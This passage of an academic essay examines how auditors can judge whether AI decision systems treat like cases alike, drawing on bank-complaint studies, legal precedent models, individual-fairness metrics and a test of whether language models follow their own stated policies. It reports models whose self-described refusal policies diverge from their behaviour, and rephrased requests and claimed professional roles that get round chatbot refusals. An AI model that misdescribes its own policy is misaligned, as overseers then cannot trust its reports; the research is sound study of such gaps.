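For his positive controls, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit the facts of 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer a stated sum, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. The difference between the two edits' effects was 49 times the largest average gap between styles for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate alone moved by 91.5 percentage points.

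The systems were clearly responding to the facts. But the ratios compare the effect of the facts with average gaps between groups, and opposite changes cancel out in those averages, so the ratios don't show that wording seldom decides a case. The disagreement rates are better evidence of how often it does. The edits also changed more than the facts, since the versions that blamed the customer sounded less confident and less coherent.

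An auditor who uses a positive control has to judge at least one difference relevant, as well as others irrelevant, so agreed irrelevant differences are not enough. Case D would be a poor control for the chatbot, because a cautious chatbot might properly refuse both A and D. A better control would replace the question about safety with one about which gland produces melatonin. Hardly anyone thinks answering this calls for a clinician, so a chatbot that refuses it is not applying the rule. The auditor can know that without having a view on the nurse.

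#### What Priest fixed in advance

The study depends on a list of 19 attributes of a complaint, which Priest sorted by relevance before testing the hypotheses about them. The attributes Priest classed as "irrelevant" included vocabulary, grammar, formality, politeness and emotional intensity. Those classed as "procedurally relevant only" included coherence, chronology and the clarity of the request. The relevant attributes included the evidence cited, the severity of the harm and the alleged bank error.

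Most of the list is uncontroversial, but Priest himself raises a doubt about emotional intensity. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to notice. Confidence is also difficult, because the study treats hedging as style in one part and as fact in another. The list classes a hesitant, hedging manner as irrelevant, but under the instructions for checking the rewrites, changing "the bank made an error" to "I think the bank may have made an error" is a factual change.

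The middle category also affects the results. With the remedies scored 0, 1 and 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap was 0.032. Priest's statistical breakdown associated 0.014 of this with irrelevant attributes and 0.010 with procedural ones. A clear, chronological complaint is easier to assess, so a bank could argue that nearly a third of the gap reflects something it may properly consider. A critic could answer that a well-run complaints office would work out the chronology itself.

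Priest separately checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts by having two outside models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare them with the originals and flag any change that might reasonably lead a careful complaints handler to a different decision. Claude flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Both had caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits that strengthened or weakened a complaint, so both could detect obvious changes. But they agreed poorly on the rewrites (kappa = 0.16), and their flags overlapped on only 1.8% of them.

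These error rates are about as large as the instability the study was measuring, so errors in the rewriting might have caused that instability. Priest checked by leaving out every rewrite that either model had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. In the sample that the models had checked, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. Undetected changes could still account for some of the remaining disagreement, especially for Jev, whose estimate was imprecise. Judging that "the facts are the same" also involves judging which changes of fact would matter, as the low agreement between the two checkers suggests.

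Priest then tried to remove the influence of style by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in the same plain, polite voice before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. It also reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it did not make either system's individual decisions detectably more stable. The rewritten complaints were also less emotional, which made any signs of distress fainter. Whether that is a benefit or a loss depends on whether emotion is irrelevant to the decision, which is disputed.

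### Whether irrelevance is disputed too

The dispute over distress is a mild case of a more general objection. Investigators of discrimination often ask whether a decision-maker would have treated someone the same way if that person's race had been different and everything else the same. Phenomenal World (2019) reports that the computer scientist Judea Pearl quoted this test from an American employment case to support his causal account of discrimination. The test looks like an ordinary consistency check, with race as the irrelevant difference.

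Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to detect discrimination by comparing two otherwise identical people. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. She thinks an investigator can recognise an action as discriminatory only with an account of the social meanings and practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given what the category is. The comparison cannot supply either, so an investigator who relies on it has assumed both.

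An auditor who changes the name on a file to vary race may change more than race, because a name can also suggest a person's age or her parents' class. If the auditor says that she changed only the race, she has decided which of these associations belong to race and which do not. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It presents medical cases to language models under eight patient identities, with two names for each group, so that the researchers can separate the effect of a particular name from the effect of the group. It also measures how much the models' decisions vary when nothing about the patient changes. But these precautions cannot establish which differences in treatment would be wrong, since a patient's sex, for instance, may sometimes be a medical reason to treat her differently.

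Many researchers avoid talk of changing someone's race by saying they change only the decision-maker's perception of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view and examine whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. The dispute continues, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites both a defence of causal models of discrimination and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism.

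Her objection is strong against audits that end in a charge of discrimination, but many audits make no such charge. An auditor doesn't need a theory of social meaning to say that a complaint's outcome should not depend on the order of the options or on a random number. The auditor who compares A with B claims only that the spelling changed the verdict and shouldn't have. The objection is also weaker against Priest's finding that wording changes individual decisions than against his finding that some groups' styles do better. The finding about groups requires a view of what those groups are and which of their writing habits a bank may hold against them.

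Even a difference that everyone calls irrelevant can be evidence of something relevant. Bad spelling might suggest that the person asking about melatonin is a child. If the company thinks this matters, the auditor can use misspellings that adults commonly make, or state in both questions that the writer is the child's father. The auditor needs the company and its critics to agree that the change she makes is irrelevant, but they can agree for different reasons.

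But people can agree and still be mistaken. Hart's slave-owners could have agreed about who deserved what. If everyone involved wrongly thinks that a feature is relevant, an auditor who waits for agreement that it is irrelevant will never test it. An audit limited to agreed differences is therefore better at protecting a company from unfair accusations than at protecting users from a prejudice that the company and its auditor share.

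### The pairs the audit leaves out

In the running example, an audit of this kind covers A and B but not A and C. The imaginary chatbot, which split half of its nurse pairs, would pass because it would be judged only on its spelling pairs. An auditor who tests only agreed differences won't collect the figure for the nurse pairs. She can still collect and publish it, as long as she presents it as a description of the chatbot's behaviour and leaves readers to decide whether that behaviour is a fault.

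A study of everyday moral disputes suggests how much such an audit could miss. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four language models judge 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The models judged each post in its original form and in several altered forms. Trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, little more than random variation would explain. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. For 37.9% of the posts, the verdict stayed the same under the trivial edits but changed with the retelling.

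Two reviewers examined 100 of the altered posts and thought that every one preserved the central conflict. It doesn't follow that the change in point of view was irrelevant. Someone describing her own quarrel has a reason to flatter herself, so a reader may reasonably trust an outsider's account more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves suggest that the models use point of view as a clue to the social situation. It's even less clear that other alterations were irrelevant. One added a remark such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which many people would count as evidence about who was to blame.

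In that study, then, a difference whose relevance people can dispute changed verdicts about three times as often as differences that nobody would defend as relevant. Differences that everyone agrees are irrelevant may matter even less as models improve. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal spellings and similar noise to texts that language models were judging. At a realistic level of noise, one kind of informal writing changed 12.0% of a Llama model's verdicts, while each kind on its own changed only about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts. If later models follow that pattern, an auditor who tests only spelling will find fewer faults over time, and the nurse's case will remain as unsettled as before.

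Even so, differences agreed to be irrelevant can tell an auditor something about borderline cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous posts. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if the model had been close to undecided. So if a misspelling changes the chatbot's verdict on melatonin, the question probably lies near the chatbot's own dividing line. This helps the auditor locate that line but doesn't show whether it is in the right place.

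Rewording a single question cannot produce many of the comparisons that make a vague rule hard to apply. Two real parents who ask about melatonin will rarely send questions that differ only in spelling. One child may be ten and the other thirteen, or one may have trouble sleeping while the other has a long flight ahead. To judge whether the chatbot treated the parents consistently, someone has to decide whether each difference matters under the rule.

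## The reply that relevance can be settled case by case

Whoever decides which differences are relevant need not rule on every possible difference in advance. Judges in common-law countries settle such questions when a case raises them, and later judges have to respect what they decided. An auditor could decide whether the child's age is relevant when two parents ask about children of different ages, and leave the question of the long flight until a comparison depends on it. This reply rejects premise 5 of the objection, which says the auditor must have a settled account of relevance before she compares any cases. Researchers have developed two ways to build a relevance criterion from individual judgments, which are to derive it from past decisions and to ask people which cases are alike.

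### How a decided case binds later ones

The philosopher John Horty has given an influential formal account of precedent that describes each case by its factors. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, calls these factors "tentative reasons" for or against a conclusion. In a trade secret dispute, for example, the fact that the owner disclosed the information favours the defendant.

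In the simplest version of the account, called the result model, a decision for one side binds every later case that is at least as strong for that side. A later case is at least as strong if it has all the factors that favoured the winner and no factors for the loser that the earlier case lacked. Suppose a court decided for side P when the factors X favoured P and the factors Y favoured the other side. In a new case with factors X′ for P and Y′ against, P must win whenever

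X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y,

where "⊆" means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

Suppose P won the earlier case on factors p1 and p2, against a single opposing factor c1. The precedent then has these effects:

| Later case | Factors for P | Factors against P | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A further reason for P | p1, p2, p3 | c1 | P must win |
| The opposing reason is gone | p1, p2 | none | P must win |
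| One reason for P is gone | p1 | c1 | The court is free |
| A new reason against P | p1, p2 | c1, c2 | The court is free |
| New reasons on both sides | p1, p2, p3 | c1, c2 | The court is free |

Without p2, the court is free to decide either way, because the earlier decision showed that p1 and p2 together outweigh c1, but not whether p1 alone does. The court's decision then becomes a precedent too, so if P wins again, later courts must accept that p1 alone outweighs c1.

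The company could use the same method for its chatbot. Suppose it reviews a fuller version of question A, in which the parent wants melatonin for only a few nights (p1) and the child is otherwise healthy (p2). The patient is a child (c1), which counts against answering, but the company decides that the chatbot should answer. The chatbot must then also answer a parent who adds that the family doctor has no objection (p3). The precedent doesn't cover a parent who leaves out the child's health, or one whose child takes a sedative.

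Horty's other version, the reason model, also uses the grounds the court gave. If the court said it decided for P because of p1, it ranked p1 above c1, and a later court is bound even in a case without p2. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a set of decisions as inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other. To use the reason model, an auditor would need the chatbot's real reasons, which its written explanations may not give. The result model needs only the facts and the verdicts.

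Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons more than they make and modify rules. He describes the procedure as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". No judge needs to have the whole ranking, and it may never be complete.

### Inconsistency without weights

A set of decisions is inconsistent if one breaks the constraint that another imposes. The example above would become inconsistent if a later court decided against P in a case with p1, p2 and p3 for P and c1 against. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two trade secret cases of this kind. The plaintiff won one but lost the other, which had more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant. In a third case, a judge may then find that one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and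 the other requires a decision for the defendant.

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, prove that any set of decisions is inconsistent exactly when some possible case would have to be decided both ways. They also show that inconsistent decisions come in pairs, since if one decision conflicts with another, the second also conflicts with the first.

To test for inconsistency, an auditor needs a list of factors and the side that each one favours, but not their weights. Suppose a system scores each case with the formula

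score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and decides for P when the score is high enough. Each x is a feature of the case and each w is its weight. If a new case is at least as strong for P, every term is at least as large as before, so the score cannot fall. This holds whether a weight is 1 or 100. In his doctoral thesis, van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, proves the result for a wide class of scoring formulas called generalised linear models. Their decisions are always fully consistent, provided that the person testing them knows which weights are positive and which are negative. Two doctors who disagree about how much a child's good health matters could therefore accept the same audit.

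The test can even resolve part of the dispute about the nurse. Someone who thinks her profession is relevant will probably think it favours answering. On that view, a chatbot that answers the parent in A must also answer the nurse in C, because C contains everything in A and a further reason to answer. Someone who thinks her profession is irrelevant reaches the same conclusion, because on that view A and C are alike. The two disagree only about a chatbot that refuses the parent and answers the nurse.

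In the imaginary audit, the chatbot gave different verdicts in 50 of 100 nurse pairs. Suppose that in 15 of them it answered the parent and refused the nurse. An auditor can count those 15 as inconsistencies without taking a side on whether the nurse's claim is relevant, and leave the other 35 for the company to consider. An audit that tested only differences both sides agree are irrelevant would have missed all 50. But the auditor needs both sides to accept that the nurse's claim doesn't count against answering. A company might disagree if people often pretended to be nurses to get round the chatbot's refusals.

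### Vague terms that depend on other vague terms

Precedents may settle very few cases if there are many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a model of trade secret law with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ (about 67 million) different cases. A lawyer who dislikes a precedent can nearly always point to some factor that distinguishes it. To address this, the paper divides the dispute into smaller issues, such as whether the owner took measures to keep outsiders from the information. Each issue depends directly on at most five other issues or five factors, so it takes at most 2⁵ = 32 precedents to settle one issue completely and fewer than 150 to settle them all.

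Ilaria Canavotto and Horty developed a theory with a similar structure in *Reasoning with Hierarchies of Open-Textured Predicates* (2023). *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025), which builds on their framework, explains that the final decision depends on decisions about intermediate concerns. For the chatbot, whether a question "calls for a clinician" might depend on whether it involves a serious risk and whether the answer must be tailored to the patient. Both terms are also vague, and each would have its own factors and precedents. If the company decides that combining melatonin with a sedative is a serious risk, that decision can guide the chatbot on other questions about sedatives, even if the other facts are quite different.

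Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, also applies his account to the meaning of open-textured terms, which suggests a different view of Hart's borderline cases. On this view, someone can decide whether the electric toy car is a "vehicle" without a complete definition, even if the word's existing meaning doesn't settle the question. That decision then constrains what people can consistently say about a larger and faster toy car.

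The legal theorist Trevor Bench-Capon objected that such hierarchies lose information, because different facts can establish an intermediate factor more or less strongly. Two questions may both involve a serious risk, one barely and the other obviously. If the company decided that some benefit outweighed the first risk, it should not have to say the same about the second. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) replied in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*. One of van Woerkom's models lets an intermediate concept take a range of values, such as a risk rated from 1 to 10, which seems to answer at least part of the objection.

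### How consistent existing data are

Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the result model on several datasets by treating each row as a decided case. They had to determine which outcome each feature favoured, and used two statistical methods to do so. One correlated each feature separately with the outcome, and the other used logistic regression, which estimates the influence of all the features together. The table gives the share of cases that conflicted with no other case.

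| Data | Cases | Consistent, using correlation | Consistent, using regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Reoffending in Florida | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Ages and criminal records from the Florida data, with outcomes set by a simple rule | 907 | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch law on repairing damage | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
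| A fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |

The outcome in the Florida dataset, where consistency was 8.1%, is whether a person reoffended within two years, which nobody decided. Van Woerkom and colleagues assumed that younger people and people with more prior offences are more likely to reoffend. But one 49-year-old woman with no prior offences did reoffend, so by the logic of precedent almost everyone younger and with a longer record should have done so too. Her case alone conflicts with those of about 2,300 people who didn't. As the researchers say, an elderly lady's offence sets no precedent for other people. When they replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a short rule based on age and prior offences, consistency rose to 100%.

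Her case also shows that one strange decision can make thousands of sensible ones count as inconsistent. Reporting only the share of consistent cases could therefore make a fairly reliable system look chaotic, so auditors should also report how many decisions cause the conflicts.

The phone company figures raise a more serious problem. Consistency rose from 59.2% to 95.6% when the researchers changed only how they worked out which side the features favoured, leaving every outcome the same. So an audit that uses no weights can still depend heavily on judgments about which side the features favour.

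Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that, when explaining an opaque system, it might be better to take the directions from the system itself. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) goes further and uses decision trees to extract the features from data with known outcomes. These methods are reasonable for explaining or predicting decisions. But an auditor who took her criterion from the verdicts she was auditing would only test whether they fit the chatbot's usual pattern. If the chatbot regularly treated a nurse's training as a reason to refuse, she would record that direction as correct and pass the chatbot.

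#### The COMPAS scores

A second study examined COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested its scores against information that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered on about 11,000 people. Only 0–14% of the risk scores were consistent, depending on the score and the method.

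This was surprising, because the program's developers describe the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five inputs, which should be fully consistent. But three of the five were missing from ProPublica's data, and the researchers think this is the most likely explanation. Two defendants might look alike in age and prior offences while one has a much worse drug problem. If the auditor's list omits a feature that the system properly uses, she will report inconsistencies that do not exist.

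The program's recommendations on how closely to supervise each defendant were much more consistent. Here the researchers had the main inputs, the risk scores. 
Of the recommendations, 84% were consistent with the raw scores as inputs (van Woerkom's thesis gives 81%), and 100% with those scores sorted into ten bands.

The rise to 100% should have been impossible, because sorting scores into bands treats some different scores as equal, which makes more cases comparable, so the number of conflicts cannot fall. When the researchers looked for the cause, they found, for example, that one man with a raw score of 0.11 was in band 8, while another with a higher score of 0.14 was in band 7. They called this an error in the dataset and noted that earlier studies seemed to have overlooked it.

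Van Woerkom later offered a different explanation. COMPAS places a score in a band by comparing it with the scores of a reference group, and his reconstruction suggests that the program used several such groups. Some were more than 99.5% male, so he thinks it likely that the groups depended partly on sex. If so, the program may have followed a policy rather than made a mistake. The test revealed a real discrepancy even though no one knew which bands the two men should have been in. But calling that discrepancy an inconsistency requires a judgment that the choice of reference group should make no difference.

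### Features that change sides

A list of factors with fixed directions assumes that a factor which favours answering in one case never favours refusing in another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects this kind of assumption. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he gives the example of a borrowed book. Normally, the fact that I borrowed it from you is a reason to return it to you. But he thinks that if I find out you had stolen it from the library, I no longer have any reason to give it back to you.

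The designers of formal models know about this problem. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote an example from Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging but together might be a reason to go. They warn that the result model may impose false constraints in such cases.

The fictional welfare benefit in their table shows how large the effect can be. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 away if the spouse is an out-patient. A computer applied these conditions to every case without error, yet under the result model only 48.5% or 71.1% of the decisions were consistent, depending on the statistical method used. Living further away helps claimants whose spouse is an out-patient and hurts those whose spouse is an in-patient, so distance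 has no fixed direction. The two methods gave it tiny coefficients with opposite signs, 0.001 and −0.01, and the researchers attribute the gap between the two percentages largely to chance. When they removed distance, type of patient and sex from the data and simplified the conditions to match, consistency rose to 100%.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a word such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They argued that nobody could do this if right actions had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. They concluded that right actions must follow some pattern in their descriptive features, even if it is too complicated for anyone to write down. A particularist can answer that only people who already have the concept can see what right actions have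 in common, just as one may need a sense of humour to see what funny remarks have in common.

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, their argument doesn't show that each relevant feature always favours the same outcome, as the auditor needs it to. It shows only that the relevant features of a learnable concept combine in some regular way. The welfare benefit follows a pattern that is easy to learn, yet distance favours awarding it in some cases and refusing it in others.

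She could solve the problem by combining distance and type of patient into one factor, "the hospital is on the correct side of the limit", but she would have to know the rule in detail to do that. With less knowledge, she could still compare in-patients only with each other, since among them living nearer never hurts a claim. She then needs to judge only how distance counts between two particular cases, not in general.

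Dancy's view leaves room for this, since he thinks that good moral judgment consists largely in telling how a feature counts in a particular situation. Particularism is therefore a strong objection to a universal list of factors, but a much weaker one to considering one pair of cases at a time. An auditor might judge that a user's claim to be a nurse favours answering in case C, but that the same claim is cause for suspicion when the user has just asked how much melatonin would knock a child out.

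Comparing one pair at a time also helps with features missing from the data. ProPublica's data described real people, who differed in many ways that nobody had recorded. An auditor who writes both questions herself can keep everything the same except the features she has judged. But she can make far fewer comparisons this way than with a general list, and hardly any between questions from real users.

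### Asking people which cases are alike

Computer scientists who work on fairness have tried to learn likeness directly from people. They need it for a definition that Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). A system is individually fair if it treats similar people similarly, or more exactly if

T(x, y) ≤ S(x, y)

for any two people x and y. S is the distance between the two people for the task in question, and T is the distance between their treatments, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the chatbot answers A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time, and we measure the distance between treatments by the difference, 0.3. The chatbot is then fair only if A and B are at least 0.3 apart, and hardly anyone would say that a few spelling mistakes put them that far apart.

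Somebody has to supply S. The ugly duckling theorem rules out getting it by counting shared properties without weighting or selecting them. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento 2019) proposes getting S from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the subject. The arbiter only answers questions about particular people and never has to state a criterion, because Ilvento thinks we can often recognise fairness in a given context without being able to describe it.

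Some of the questions are easy, such as "Is x closer to y or to z?" Others ask for a number and are much harder to answer consistently. Ilvento's method asks as few of the hard ones as possible. It picks a reference person r, uses easy questions to rank everyone by closeness to r, and then asks for numbers at selected points in the ranking. With N people, it needs on the order of N log N easy questions, but the number of hard ones grows only with log N for a given level of precision. It then estimates the distance between any two people as

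|S(r, x) − S(r, y)|.

This estimate can be too low but, apart from a small rounding error, never too high. Low estimates are safe for a system's designer because they only make the system treat people more alike than it has to. Ilvento combines several reference people to make the estimates less crude.

An auditor instead needs an upper limit on the distance between two questions. She can calculate this limit, S(r, x) + S(r, y), from the same answers. Suppose the arbiter places the nurse's question C and the sedative question D each at a distance of 0.3 from A. The estimated distance between C and D is then 0, although they may be as much as 0.6 apart. An auditor who relied on the estimate would accuse the chatbot of unfairness for answering the nurse and sending the other parent to a doctor. If she uses the upper limit, she will not make false accusations, though she will overlook some faults.

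Ilvento's main results also assume that there is one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree, and that no arbiter changes her mind. In a relaxed version, the arbiter may give slightly inaccurate numbers or call a comparison too close to judge.

#### A trial with former jurors

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a measure of similarity from people's answers. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their checks for care and attention. Each participant rated how likely each of the same 200 defendants was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether that defendant should get bail.

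On average, the respondents would have granted bail to 43.1% of the defendants they thought likely to reoffend, but the figure for individual respondents ranged from 0% to 95.6%. This variation isn't necessarily a problem for an audit, because two people can agree about which defendants are alike and still disagree about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

The researchers then used several methods to learn a measure of similarity from the ratings of 140 defendants, and tested it on the other 60. The learned measures were much better than ordinary geometric distance at predicting which defendants would get closer ratings, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. When the researchers applied one of the methods to COMPAS's own scores, its error rate on such comparisons was 0.38 or 0.39, compared with 0.40 for ordinary distance. For pairs of scores that were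 further apart, its error rate was 0.30 or 0.31, compared with 0.35 for ordinary distance. Wang and colleagues describe this as a large margin, but the error ranges they report overlap.

The study's design also limits what it can show about fairness, because the researchers settled the main question of relevance before respondents saw any defendants. They inferred which defendants were alike from the respondents' ratings of risk instead of asking them, so two defendants counted as similar if they seemed equally likely to reoffend. A respondent who thought that a defendant's dependent children mattered for bail could not express this in a rating of risk. The researchers also paid a bonus for bail decisions that matched what the defendants later did, which encouraged respondents to predict behavior rather than judge fairness.

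#### Disagreement and incommensurable values

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) helps to explain when it is justified to average the answers of arbiters who disagree. If many people measure someone's height with a ruler and their errors are random, the average comes close to the true height. They argue that fairness is different because it is "essentially contested", meaning that people have several conflicting ideas of what it is. Debates about the right formula for fairness are therefore debates about values, and researchers should conduct them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics.

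The same argument applies to similarity, since most of the moral judgments in individual fairness are made in choosing S. Suppose half the arbiters think that the nurse's training is irrelevant and put C at a distance of 0 from A, while the other half put it at 0.3. The average is 0.15, which none of them believes. An auditor who uses it is adopting a compromise between two moral views, not measuring likeness more accurately. The compromise may be sensible, but it needs a defence.

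The philosopher Will Fleisher made four criticisms of individual fairness in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). A system can treat similar people similarly and still treat them all unfairly. Similarity measures learned from people may contain their implicit biases, and Ilvento assumes only that her arbiter has no explicit ones. Choosing a measure requires moral judgments, so individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness. Finally, some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale.

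An auditor can accept that she needs prior moral judgments, because she is looking for inconsistencies and not trying to define fairness. Incommensurability is a harder problem for her. A careful arbiter might be unable to say whether A is closer to C, where the speaker is a nurse, or to D, where the child takes a sedative. A small change would usually settle a comparison that was merely too close to call, but making the speaker a senior nurse would not settle this one. Precedents handle such cases better because they require no common scale. The result model leaves the court free to decide either way when a new case has extra reasons on both sides, and it does not assign weights to those reasons.

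### Whether many small judgments add up to the presupposition

Most of the recent work that bears on audits concerns precedent. It includes Horty's book, van Woerkom's thesis, and research on what to do when precedents conflict. In *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2022) report that such conflicts are common in practice. They would rather give priority to more authoritative precedents than delete cases until the rest agree. According to van Woerkom, the Dutch police already use systems based on this kind of reasoning to handle fraud reports and classify web shops. But in 2025 he listed a test of real judges' bail decisions as future work, although the model was originally meant to describe how courts reason.

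The existing tests also use tables in which the features are already separate columns. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* notes that factors are easiest to assign when people apply on a form, as they do for welfare benefits. Parents who ask a chatbot about melatonin write in their own words, so a person or another model has to read each question and decide which factors it contains before an auditor can apply a precedent to it. That decision can also be borderline, such as whether "he gets drowsy from his allergy pills" counts as taking a sedative.

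So an auditor who works case by case still has to judge what is relevant. She does so when she puts a factor on her list, when she decides which side it favours, and each time she finds it in a question. An arbiter does so with every answer. A critic could say that these judgments are just the account of relevance that the objection requires, given piece by piece.

This is partly right about a general list of factors. An auditor who applies one list to all cases treats every unlisted feature as irrelevant, and the list determines whether any two cases have the same factors. She therefore has something close to a settled account of relevance, although she hasn't settled the weights. But an auditor who compares A with C needs to know only that a nurse's claim doesn't count against answering that question. She can judge this without knowing whether age, travel or a doctor's approval is relevant,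 and after she has begun comparing other pairs, so premises 4 and 5 are both false of her.

Small judgments are also easier to challenge than a complete account. A pharmacist can correct the auditor about sedatives without having a view on nurses, and the company can reject one precedent and keep the others. The auditor can find conflicts between her own rulings with the same test she uses on the chatbot.

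However, the order in which cases arise may influence the result. When p1 alone is set against c1, the precedent leaves the court free to decide either way, and later courts must follow its decision. Two auditors who began with the same precedent but met different cases next could end up with different criteria, both consistent. Neither could show from the precedents alone that the other was mistaken. Whether a decision deserves to be followed just because somebody made it is a separate question.

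The nurse's case is still difficult when it first arises. If the chatbot refuses the parent and answers the nurse, the company has no earlier decision that settles whether her training justifies the difference. It has to decide that on the merits, as Hart said judges must in the penumbra of a rule, and the precedent will only help with later cases involving nurses.

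## Whether the model's internals can supply the criterion

An auditor who cannot get the company to decide about the nurse might look for the answer in the chatbot. It answers some questions and refuses others, so something inside it must determine which differences between questions change its verdicts. If she could identify that and use it as her relevance criterion, she would not have to supply one herself, and premise 3 of the objection would be false. She could ask the chatbot to state its policy, measure how close two questions are in its activations, or find out which features of a question affect its verdicts.

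### Asking the model for its policy

Asking a model what policy it follows is the easiest method, although its answer may be wrong. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether such answers match what models do. Mittal calls the test reflexive because the same model supplies both the policy and the behaviour.

Four language models each answered five questions about their policy on each of 45 kinds of potentially harmful request. One question was about the conditions under which the model complies, and another was about whether a fictional or professional context changes its response. A judge model then sorted the stated policies into types. Under an absolute rule, the model refuses every request of that kind. A conditional rule names exceptions, and an adaptive rule also depends on how the user frames the request. Policies too vague to test counted as opaque. The models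 then gave 47,496 responses to requests from three existing benchmarks, in fresh conversations that didn't mention these policies. A model's consistency score is the share of testable responses that match its stated rule, averaged over the kinds of request.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 |
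| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 |

The score for o4-mini leaves out the 13 kinds of request on which it gave no usable policy. On hate speech, for instance, it replied only that it couldn't share that. When Mittal penalised it for these gaps, its score fell to 0.568, about the same as GPT-4.1's. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may describe themselves more accurately.

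There are also reasons for caution about the low scores. Every violation came from one benchmark, and 9,000 of its 9,450 requests were rewrites of the other 450, including versions in dialect, with misspellings or in Chinese. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and only 23% of the rewrites. But the program that sorted the responses looked for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted a substantial reply without one as compliance, so it may have missed refusals in other languages. The judge that classified the policies was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, although Mittal describes it as external to them. This probably made little difference, since a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 156 of the 180 classifications, and most of the disagreements were about o4-mini.

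Even with an accurate score, an auditor would not know whether to correct the policy or the behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it refuses all requests for religious proselytizing, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It broke this policy in all ten requests on the subject. Hardly anyone would object to the post, so the mistake seems to be in the policy.

Even a perfectly accurate self-description from a chatbot would be a poor basis for classifying the nurse's case. GPT-4.1's stated policy is that it may give more technical detail about surveillance to people with a professional purpose. If a chatbot described the same policy for medical questions, A and C would not be like cases under that description. But the four models gave the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 kinds of request. An auditor who took her criterion from whichever model the company used might therefore have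 to reclassify A and C when the company changed suppliers, even if the company's rule about medical advice stayed the same.

### Looking for knowledge through consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model has learned rather than what it states. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. She subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't separate the versions. She then trains a probe to turn the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true.

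Training a probe normally requires correct answers. This one instead minimises

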